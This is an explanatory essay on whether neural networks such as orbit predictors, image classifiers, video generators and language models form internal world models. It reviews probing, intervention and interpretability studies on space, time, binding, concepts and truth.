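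### Is an ellipse-fitting network a world model?

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu argues that world models are not unique. People can predict the flight of a ball without calculating forces, probably by continuing a familiar curve, and he sees no reason to deny that they have a model of its motion. He thinks a network that continues ellipses also has a world model, but a different one from Newton's.

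He could be right under the minimal definition. The axes and orientation of an ellipse correspond to real features of an orbit, so a network that relied on them to predict positions would have a structure-preserving representation that guides its output. It would also be doing more than matching stored paths, since it could fit an ellipse it had never encountered.

The original network could not have predicted its training data any better by computing forces, as Newton's model does, than by fitting ellipses. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. They calculated the orbits with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, which ellipses can't describe.

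The fine-tuning test for orbits also favours Newton's way of describing them. In the corridor and Othello, the test depends only on whether two histories lead to the same state, so how a network encodes that state doesn't matter. For the planets, the new tasks were linear functions of positions, velocities and masses. Kepler's description, which uses the shape of an ellipse and the planet's place on it, contains much of the same information, but a function that is linear in position and velocity is generally not linear in Kepler's terms. The new tasks could therefore be hard to learn from 100 examples even for a network with a good Keplerian model.

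It isn't clear that the original network, Vafa and colleagues' transformer, had such a model. Liu's post says that it learned Kepler's laws, but the probes that found ellipses were trained on other networks, which received continuous coordinates. For the original network, Liu and colleagues reported only a poor map of space.

Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked about equally well on the task they shared. According to MIT's account, he says that Newton's ideas, unlike Kepler's, generalised to new tasks. On Andreas's scale of models, a network that had learned Kepler's model would be like an orrery, and one that had learned Newton's would be closer to a simulator.

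The two kinds of network should also behave differently after a disturbance. Suppose a passing star pushes a planet onto a new ellipse. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until all 100 positions came from the new orbit. A network that computes the force from the latest positions would follow the new orbit almost at once.

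## Do image and video models represent objects and physics or surface cues?

Networks that classify photographs or generate video start from pixels, whereas the networks in the orbit experiments were given the planets' positions. An object in a picture usually appears alongside other things, such as a typical background, and a network can often do well by responding to these instead of the object. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and the skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers is an example.

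### An elephant's skin on a cat

Many researchers assumed that image classifiers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with images whose shape and texture conflict. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

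They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, the photographs behind the 2012 contest. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

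The training data explain much of this. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on these pictures, the patch network scored only 10% by the same measure on new repainted pictures, while ResNet-50 scored 79%. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, this ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. ResNet-50's design therefore allows it to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs does little to encourage this.

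Hermann, Chen and Kornblith reported in 2020 that probes could recover shape from the activations of networks that mostly classified images by texture. These networks met the information condition for shape but made little use of that information.

Later, larger models choose shape much more often on this test. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported that ViT-22B, an image transformer with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87% of the time. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos used image generators as classifiers by adding noise to a picture and checking which label best helped the generator remove it. Google's Imagen chose the shape 99% of the time, slightly more often than people. The texture bias reported in 2018 is not a general property of neural networks. But the test covers only one shortcut, so a network that passes it may still rely on others.

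### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. The network's AUC is the probability that it gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

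Pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia but only 20% of the others. A rule that used only the name of the institution scored 0.861 on the same test. Another network correctly identified the institution for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the institution, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

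To test whether the pneumonia network exploited such clues, Zech and colleagues put together training sets with 10,000 images from each institution. Pneumonia was always present in 5% of the images overall, but they varied how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

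As the institution became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network did better on test images where that link held and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. But the network trained on data with equal pneumonia rates across institutions scored 0.732 there, so it had also learned something about the disease.

Researchers can train a network not to use a shortcut once they know about it. Janizek and Erion (2020) did this in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, where the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. Their classifier did better than a standard one at outside hospitals.

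### Curves, cars and doors

GoogLeNet usually classified images by texture in the conflict test, yet researchers have found detectors for curves and objects inside it. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how its units combine lines into curves and, in later layers, parts into objects. One car unit takes input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. The group later set a network's weights by hand, following their account of how the curve detectors work, and the resulting units behaved similarly to the originals.

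These detectors are consistent with the texture results. A unit that detects windows above wheels represents an arrangement of parts, but it can do so without the outline of the whole car, and the network can still give more weight to texture when it classifies an image.

David Bau and colleagues tested whether networks use such units. In a scene classifier, switching off the few units that mattered most for a category, such as ski resorts, made the network much worse at recognising it. In an image generator, switching on the units for doors added doors to buildings but generally not to the sky, so the units' effect depended on the rest of the scene.

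### Depth in an image generator

Stable Diffusion generates images by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) asked in *Beyond Surface Statistics* whether the model represents the scene it is drawing. They studied a version trained without information about depth.

They trained linear probes to predict which pixels of the finished image would belong to the main object and how near each part of the scene would be. Other networks supplied the right answers by analysing the finished images. To score the object probe, they compared the predicted region A with the actual region B by

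Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap.

| Probe | Trained generator | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main object (Dice, higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.95 |

The probe could outline the object at the second of 15 steps, when a person looking at the image sees almost nothing but noise.

To test whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues moved the object's outline by about 100 pixels in each direction in a 512-pixel-wide image. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the probe gave the new outline, much as Li and colleagues had edited the Othello board. They kept the prompt and starting noise the same. In the finished images, the object's median overlap with the new outline was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. Editing the depth map also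 changed the depth of the finished scene as intended. Later edits could not effectively move the object, because the layout was already set.

The generator therefore has a representation of the scene's layout that meets the information and use conditions. But a depth map covers only what is visible from one viewpoint. It contains nothing about an object's weight or how the object would move if hit, and a video generator would need that information.

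### Simple laws of motion

OpenAI titled its 2024 report on the video generator Sora *Video generation models as world simulators*. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this idea on small generators whose training data they controlled completely. They trained generators of the same general type as Sora on up to three million simulated videos of balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. A generator received the first three frames of a video and had to produce the rest.

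For a ball at constant speed, the law is simple. If xₜ is the ball's position in frame t, then

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

A generator that used this rule would be right at any speed. Kang and colleagues measured the average difference between the ball's speed in the generated video and its true speed. On new videos with speeds and sizes within the training range, a generator with 310 million weights had an error of 0.012. This was almost perfect, since the measuring method gave an error of 0.010 even on the true videos. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger generator reliably reduced it.

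Kang and colleagues call the generators' behaviour "case-based", meaning that they imitate the closest training example instead of following the law. In one experiment, the training videos contained only speeds from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4. When the first frames showed a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. When the gap was narrower, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

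It is less clear how the generator determines which training video is closest. In another experiment, all the balls in the training videos were fast. When some of them moved left, the generator sometimes made a slow ball moving right turn round. Kang and colleagues suggest that it matched the slow ball to a leftward video. But the slow ball is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to one moving left, so the generator must have compared the videos in some other way.

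Colour mattered more than shape. In all 1,400 tests, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a square or a red square into a ball when given frames of one. Although the training videos never showed a blue ball, every object in them kept its shape, so a generator that had learned this would have kept the ball's shape too. By comparing other pairs of properties, Kang and colleagues found that the generators prioritised colour, followed by size, speed and shape.

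The generators did better when they had to recombine familiar objects. Each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding with one another and with a red ball. Kang and colleagues kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible results on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 18% |
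| 60 | 6 million | 10% |

Kang and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety of combinations. But the number of videos rose along with the variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People also judged these results by eye, which is a more lenient test than measuring speeds.

Commercial generators are larger and learn from far more varied video, so fewer situations fall outside their training data. They may fail less often for this reason alone, without having learned a physical law. *PhysWeep* (2026) tests publicly available generators for the same case-based behaviour by varying one physical quantity at a time. This is difficult if a generator rarely produces a measurable clip. For two unusual pendulum frequencies, only one of 110 attempts with LTX-Video passed the study's checks.

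### A network that detects impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears, and measuring how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test to V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. It doesn't predict pixels. One part of the network, the encoder f, turns video into activations, and another, the predictor p, predicts the activations for the hidden part. Garrido and colleagues defined the network's "surprise" as its prediction error:

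surprise = ‖p(f(past frames)) − f(actual next frames)‖₁

They showed the network pairs of videos that were alike except for one impossible event, and counted an answer as correct if the impossible video produced the larger error. V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs in one test set, IntPhys, but only 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. Results for a smaller version show which properties it had learned:

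| Property | Test set | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Hidden objects continue to exist | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The trained network did not do significantly better than untrained ones on collisions or on the rule that solid objects can't pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, or that the network processes too few frames per second to follow them.

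The paired design is a strength because a network can't succeed by recognising an object or background that appears in both videos. But for each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the length of the preceding video that gave the best score, which favours the model. They did the same for the rival models, which still did little better than untrained networks.

LeCun, a co-author, has long argued for predicting activations rather than generating pixels, and the results fit his view. But they are weak evidence for a general difference, because the study tested only one network that predicts pixels, and it was not a large video generator. Garrido and colleagues say that such models might still acquire an understanding of intuitive physics.

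### Veo 3 and the physics benchmarks

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, make a much broader claim, that Google's video generator Veo 3 can solve a wide range of visual tasks without further training when given a starting image and an instruction. For example, they report that it found a legal route through 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor. If all the mazes were equally hard, a success rate of about one in seven per attempt would be enough to produce the 78% result.

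The evidence on physics is weaker. Wiedemer and colleagues include examples of buoyancy, air resistance and burning, but they made only 12 videos per task and judged the results themselves. They took a single success as a sign that the model has the ability. None of the seven tasks they measured was about physics.

Veo 3 also uses a language model to rewrite prompts before the video generator receives them. If the language model adds that a stone sinks, the video may show it sinking because of that text. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes and two other tasks, but those tasks were not about physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same problem for generated video in general, noting that an apple may fall because the model represents the scene's dynamics or because the prompt describes the fall.

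In two benchmarks from 2026, video generators scored lower on physics than on appearance. *Physics Question Scene Graph* scores each video using automatically generated questions about it. Sora 2 scored 0.95 out of 1 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. *PVBench* found the same gap in six generators. One of them, SANA-Video 2.0, scored 58.2 out of 100 for perceptual quality and 39.0 for common sense about behaviour and causes.

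*Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in turn. When a falling ball hits another, for instance, the result of the collision depends on the ball's speed at the end of the fall. *Apple-π* concludes that the models are weak at carrying the physical state from one stage to the next. But the lower scores could also come from errors adding up across stages. A model that independently got each of two stages right 80% of the time would get both right only 64% of the time.

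Some video generators do much better when another program supplies the motion. *Video-Coder* (2026) writes a program for the 3D software Blender, which renders a plain draft video with the right movements. A generator then adds the appearance. With this draft, the generator MiniMax-H3 averaged 78.19% on the physics part of the benchmark VBench-2.0, 24 points higher than without it. But the older generator CogVideoX-1.5 scored 77.04% without a draft. Either it represents physics much better than MiniMax-H3 does, or the benchmark partly measures something else.

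### What a decisive test would hold fixed

Most of these scores depend on whether a video looks plausible. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it doesn't visibly break. Under these laws, objects can't float or pass through each other. A generator can earn these points by imitating how things usually move. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current generators capture regularities associated with physical behaviour but aren't strictly constrained by physical laws.

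Suppose a video generator has been trained only on balls moving at speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, and the first frames it is given show a ball moving at 2. A generator that follows the law of inertia would keep the ball at 2, while one that imitates the closest training example would slow it to 1.25. A viewer might find both videos equally realistic, but measuring the ball's speed would distinguish them.

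A decisive test would therefore use cases in which the physical law and the closest training example predict different results, so the researchers would need to know the training data. They would vary only the ball's speed, keeping its colour and size, the background, the prompt and the starting noise the same. The prompt would not mention the outcome. They would then measure whether the generated motion changes by the amount the law predicts.

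Kang and colleagues' experiments come close to this, but they did not examine the generators' internal workings. The remaining step would be to find where such a generator represents a ball's speed, change that representation as Chen and colleagues did for an object's position, and see whether the ball then moves at the new speed. If it did so only within the training range, the generator would be using a representation of speed but would not have a general law of motion.

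## Do language models represent the world that their text describes?

A chess network receives the whole board and a video generator receives pictures of falling balls, but a language model trained on text alone receives only sentences about things like cities and spiders. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that it doesn't understand the words it uses, however well it writes.

### The dictionary and the octopus

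The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described and named the grounding problem in 1990. A dictionary defines words with other words. Someone who knew none of the words could look up definitions forever without learning what any of them stands for.

Bender and Koller addressed this question in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment in which an octopus stands in for a language model. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and write to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. It can keep up small talk, but then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't work out an answer, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick"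 with anything.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because the training text contains plenty of such advice and their claim is about meaning, not usefulness. Their argument combines three claims:

- Training on text teaches a system only how words relate to one another.
- Meaning requires a connection between words and something outside language.
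- The relations among words don't supply that connection.

Philosophers have denied each of these claims. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that text lacks the connection. They rely on a theory by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which a name refers to a thing because a chain of speakers leads back to the occasion when someone first gave the thing that name. A person who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano, or believes only false things about him, can still refer to him by using the name as others do. If a language model belongs to the same community of speakers, its words could refer to things in the same way.

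Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several answers. Koch argues that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because engineers built it to continue existing usage, while Pepp drops the requirement. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the case is harder when a model names something it has just made, such as part of a picture drawn in text characters, because no earlier speaker has used that name.

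Piantadosi and Hill argue that a word can have meaning without being connected to a thing in the world. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to what they stand for. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and people's writing contains plenty of evidence about those roles. Critics reply that any change to one concept would then change the meaning of all the others, and that statistical correlations between words may not amount to inferences.

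Mollo and Millière argue that training teaches language models more than relations among words. They accept that a representation needs a function, as a frog's fly detector has the function of detecting flies, and that learning to predict text may not give a model's internal states a function that concerns the world. But developers later train chatbots on human ratings, which favour factually accurate answers. This training selects internal states partly because they help the model describe the world accurately. If so, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to represent the world, and having one would not be enough.

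These replies need different kinds of evidence. Inherited reference concerns the words a model produces, and even a system that copied sentences from a stored table could have it, so it is little evidence that the model has an internal record of what the words describe. The other two replies depend on what happens inside the model. A concept with the right role should affect many different inferences, and a state whose function is to track a fact should help determine the model's answer.

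### Maps of places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, represents where real places are. They gave the models 39,585 place names, one at a time, and saved the activations at the last token of each name. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude. Other probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when *The New York Times* published a headline.

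These are the R² values for new names in the largest model, which has 70 billion weights:

| Names | R² |
|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Larger models gave more accurate maps, and asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference.

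A probe can produce a map even if the model doesn't have one. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in. During training, the probe could learn that "in France" goes with 46 degrees north and 2 degrees east, and so put every French town in the middle of France. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing would score 0.5. The largest model scored 0.071 when the country was in the probe's training data and 0.164 when it was not. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, because the model might instead store membership in larger or smaller regions.

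### Can word associations explain the map?

Places near each other also tend to appear with the same words. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the map these associations can explain by repeating the experiment with static word vectors, which summarise the words that each word tends to appear with. A word has the same vector in every sentence, and for names of several words he averaged the vectors. The vectors of eastern places resembled those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places were closer to the vectors of the American universities "ucla" and "purdue".

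An average can't tell which of several places called Springfield is meant. Barenholtz therefore also used static vectors for Wikipedia articles, each of which belongs to one particular place. The table compares the methods on 5,984 places:

| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
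| Activations of Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², and they also match Llama on historical figures' years of death. But Pythia's map of places is more accurate, with a median error less than half that of the article vectors. The article vectors also had an advantage, because each was already linked to the right place and they were learned from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the list of places.

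Barenholtz also showed that a high R² requires knowing only which country each place is in. Guessing the average position of the places in that country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than either language model. Within a country, Llama's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitude and 0.23 with the true longitude. When he left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing that continent's average position.

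Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the language models. He removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, well above those of the original probe. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's activations therefore contain some geographic detail beyond the country and these simple associations, though, as he says, a richer record of associations might account for that detail.

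But any knowledge of geography that a model gets from text has to come from how people use words. Finding the information in word associations shows that a successful probe isn't enough evidence of a map, but it doesn't show that the model failed to make one. The same limit applies to *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026), which recovered chronological and spatial order without training a probe, from the vectors that models output to summarise a text. This makes it less likely that the order is an artifact of training a probe, but the method can't show whether a model uses the order.

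Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs that the models use these representations. They found individual neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions and whose activity varied with the place or date. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they held one such "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

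There is therefore some evidence that the date representations meet the use condition. However, the neuron may only make certain digits more likely after "19". A better test would be whether changing the neuron's activation also changed the model's answer to a question such as whether the author could have owned a television. For places, the probes and neurons show only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could change a town's position in the activations and see whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring towns and the route to the coast also changed.

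### Who has what in a story

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* compares a language model's maps of places to ordinary maps, because towns don't move. It compares the model's record of who is doing what in a story to an orrery, a moving mechanical model of the solar system, because the situation in a story changes from sentence to sentence.

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied whether language models keep a record of the situation a text describes. Their models read descriptions of changing situations, such as a row of beakers that someone fills, mixes and drains. Linear probes could often read an object's current contents from the activations, even when the text hadn't stated them since the last change. The researchers then combined activations from two versions of a text, one in which someone drained the first beaker and one in which someone drained the second. The model's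 continuations tended to fit a situation in which both beakers were empty. Neither version described this situation, so the model was using its record of the beakers.

A model also has to keep track of which fact belongs to whom. Consider this text: "Alice lives in the capital city of France. Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand." If the activations recorded only that Alice, Bob, France and Thailand had come up, the model couldn't say where Bob lives. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models solve this with what they call binding IDs. In simplified form, the activations are

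Alice: a(Alice) + e₁  France: c(France) + f₁

Bob: a(Bob) + e₂  Thailand: c(Thailand) + f₂

The first part of each sum represents the person or country, and the second works like a numbered tag. The model identifies where Bob lives by matching his tag to a country's. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by adding the difference between the tags, f₂ − f₁, to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the text had not changed.

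This meets the use condition, and it is the kind of recombinable structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked. Feng and Steinhardt found these tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but also found a multiple-choice task that a model solved without them. The tags record what a text says, whether or not it is true, so they are evidence that the model represents the situation described, but not that it represents the real Alice or the real France.

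### From Dallas to Austin

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model could do the same, or it could have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin". In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also examined addition, Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to find out which of these the model does.

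"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped activate features for saying "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin could not produce this answer, so the model was using the state as an intermediate step. Alongside this inference, the model also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

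The same study examined how the model writes rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned word therefore affected the words that came before it.

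Both examples meet the use condition. But Anthropic warned that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the method rather than the model. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words also took several hours of work, which limited how many cases the researchers could check.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

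Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied such intermediate steps with another method, mostly in the later model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to.

For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change to the activation vector h would change the vectors at the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

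J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average leaves out what is specific to any one text. Multiplying it by the weights that turn the last layer into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Across texts in general, an activation that points strongly in the direction for "spider" tends to make the model say "spider" at some point.

One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but its direction was strongly active in the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it with the direction for "ant". If V contains the two directions and c the activation's coordinates along them, the new activation is

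h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two numbers exchanged. For example, if the activation had a coordinate of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", it would now have 0.5 and 3. Everything else about it would stay the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping the step for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that matched the alternative became the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

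The exchange might have worked because the direction for "ant" contained a little of the direction for "6", so that the researchers inserted the answer along with the animal. To test this, they also exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two changes worked. Exchanging the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier on average. If that exchange had worked by inserting the answer, both changes would have taken effect at the same layers, so the model evidently worked out the answer from the animal.

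An experiment with rhyme gave a similar result. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The direction for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it with the direction for "light" at every token, the line ended in "morning light".

### One concept, many inferences

The study's most relevant experiment for Piantadosi and Hill's view tested whether different inferences use the same representation. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same change led the model to give China's capital, language and continent instead. A link between "France" and "Paris" could not explain all three answers, because it contains no information about language.

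Across countries, months, animals and number words, the exchange made the expected answer the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were most common where the original direction was only weakly active, so the model may represent the concepts in those cases in some other form. The representation therefore serves as a general concept in some cases, but the experiment doesn't show that it does in most.

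Although these directions are defined by words, another of their examples makes it less plausible that the model only moves from one word to another. They asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the model gave the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active. When the researchers replaced them with the directions for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The representation was therefore not tied to the language of the question or the answer. The result doesn't connect the representation to actual big things, so someone who thinks that meaning requires such a connection can accept it and still deny that the model represents the world.

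Information can also affect what a model writes without passing through these directions. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues had a model read a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model must have used another record of the language for these tasks.

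The same intervention can make a model seem to depend on a representation or not, depending on the question. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step. But the model did about as well as before on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and at finding answers in a given text. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model reasons with the concepts those directions represent.

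Gurnee and colleagues compare the directions to the "global workspace", a theory of the brain in which a small part of the information the brain processes becomes available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study, begins by distinguishing thoughts that people can describe and control from processing they are unaware of. The researchers claim only that the directions and the workspace have similar functions. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they don't claim that models have the brain's architecture or that monitoring these directions would reveal every plan a model makes.

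The method covers only concepts named by a single token, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of its results. It also lists concepts without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without showing which belongs to which, so the method would need something like Feng and Steinhardt's tags to describe a whole situation. Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. *J-Space*, an article on the platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model but does not independently repeat the main experiments.

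### Truth and negation

If a language model represents facts about the world, it might also represent whether a statement is true. Several groups have trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods on negated statements. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is not in France" as false. According to Millière and Buckner, probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements like those they were trained on. The probes were probably detecting a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences, such as being the kind of sentence found on Wikipedia.

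A result worse than chance is informative, because a probe that found nothing relevant would be right about half the time. In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation. They found that true and false statements differ along two directions, g and q. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

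t × g + t × p × q

For positive statements, p is 1, so a probe trained only on them will learn the direction g + q. If g and q are at right angles, its score for a new statement is

t × (‖g‖² + p‖q‖²)

If g has length 1 and q has length 1.5, a true positive statement scores 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, but a true negated one scores 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, so the probe classifies it as false. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed for a similar reason, because the feature they were trained to detect also depended on a second variable.

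Probes trained to detect truth in a language model's activations can fail on negated statements if they are trained only on affirmative ones. A probe trained on both can separate the direction that tracks truth in both kinds of statement from the one that reverses under negation. Bürger and colleagues reported that such a probe distinguished simple true and false statements with about 94% accuracy, including kinds of statement it had not trained on. The earlier failure therefore reflected how those probes were trained and doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth. But this probe could still be detecting what people generally say, which agrees with the truth for most simple statements.

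Herrmann and Levinstein also require that a belief-like representation be consistent, that the same probe work in different subject areas, and that the model use the representation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested the last requirement in 2023. They asked a language model to label statements as true or false and moved its activations along a direction found with a probe. The model then tended to label false statements as true, or true ones as false. This result meets the requirement for labelling simple statements, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same representation when it writes an essay or answers a question.

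### Facts that work in one direction

Anyone who knows that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also knows who her son is. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

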